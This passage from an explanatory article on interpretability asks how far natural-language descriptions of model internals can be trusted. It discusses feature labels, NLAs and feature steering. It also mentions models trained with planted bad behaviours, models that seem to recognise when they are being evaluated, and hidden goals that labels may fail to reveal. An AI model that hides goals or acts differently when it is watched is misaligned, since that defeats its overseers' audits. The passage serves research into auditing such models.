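Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that Anthropic's technical paper was careful about this. The paper lists invented details among the limitations, advises readers to look for recurring themes instead of trusting single claims, and backs up its case studies with other methods. But the company's announcement described NLAs as "turning Claude's thoughts into text", and some news coverage later presented the descriptions as the model's actual thoughts.

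### Rough labels as a starting point

An inaccurate label can be useful if someone tests it before relying on it. Huang and colleagues thought GPT-4's descriptions could help researchers explore hypotheses despite the error rates they had found. Even a label with 10% precision greatly narrows the search for a researcher studying profanity with a dictionary of a million features, and a few experiments will expose a bad label.

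Gao and colleagues tested a feature label in an SAE for GPT-2 small. They wrote a prompt, calculated which features most affected the predictions they were interested in, and read examples of text that activated those features. One feature seemed to represent profanity. When they forced it to a negative value, the model swore much less, though it still sometimes copied swear words from the prompt. The drop in swearing supports the label as a guide to what the feature does, but the copying shows that the model has at least one other way to produce the same words.

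NLAs can help in the same way. Šekrst and Geld report that an auditing system with access to an NLA, but not to the training data, found the cause of a bad behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. They suggest separating the part of a description that identifies a state from the part about what the state does, and treating the second part as a hypothesis until someone has tested it by changing the state. The method that turned "rabbit" into "mouse" could make such tests fairly easy.

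Descriptions are hardest to test in the cases that matter most for safety. When descriptions suggested that a model believed it was being evaluated, Anthropic's researchers made the prompts more realistic, and the descriptions changed as expected. But Šekrst and Geld point out that they would also have changed if the model's internal state represented only that the prompt looked artificial. In the auditing experiment, researchers knew the right answer because they had planted it, but nobody has such an answer for a hidden goal in a commercial model.

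Labels are also much less useful for showing that something is absent. A misleading label on a harmless feature wastes an experiment, which is less serious than a dangerous feature going untested because its label sounds harmless. Someone who searches a list of labels for "deception" and finds nothing has learned little about the model, because the descriptions of even GPT-2's best-described neurons left out half of what activated them.
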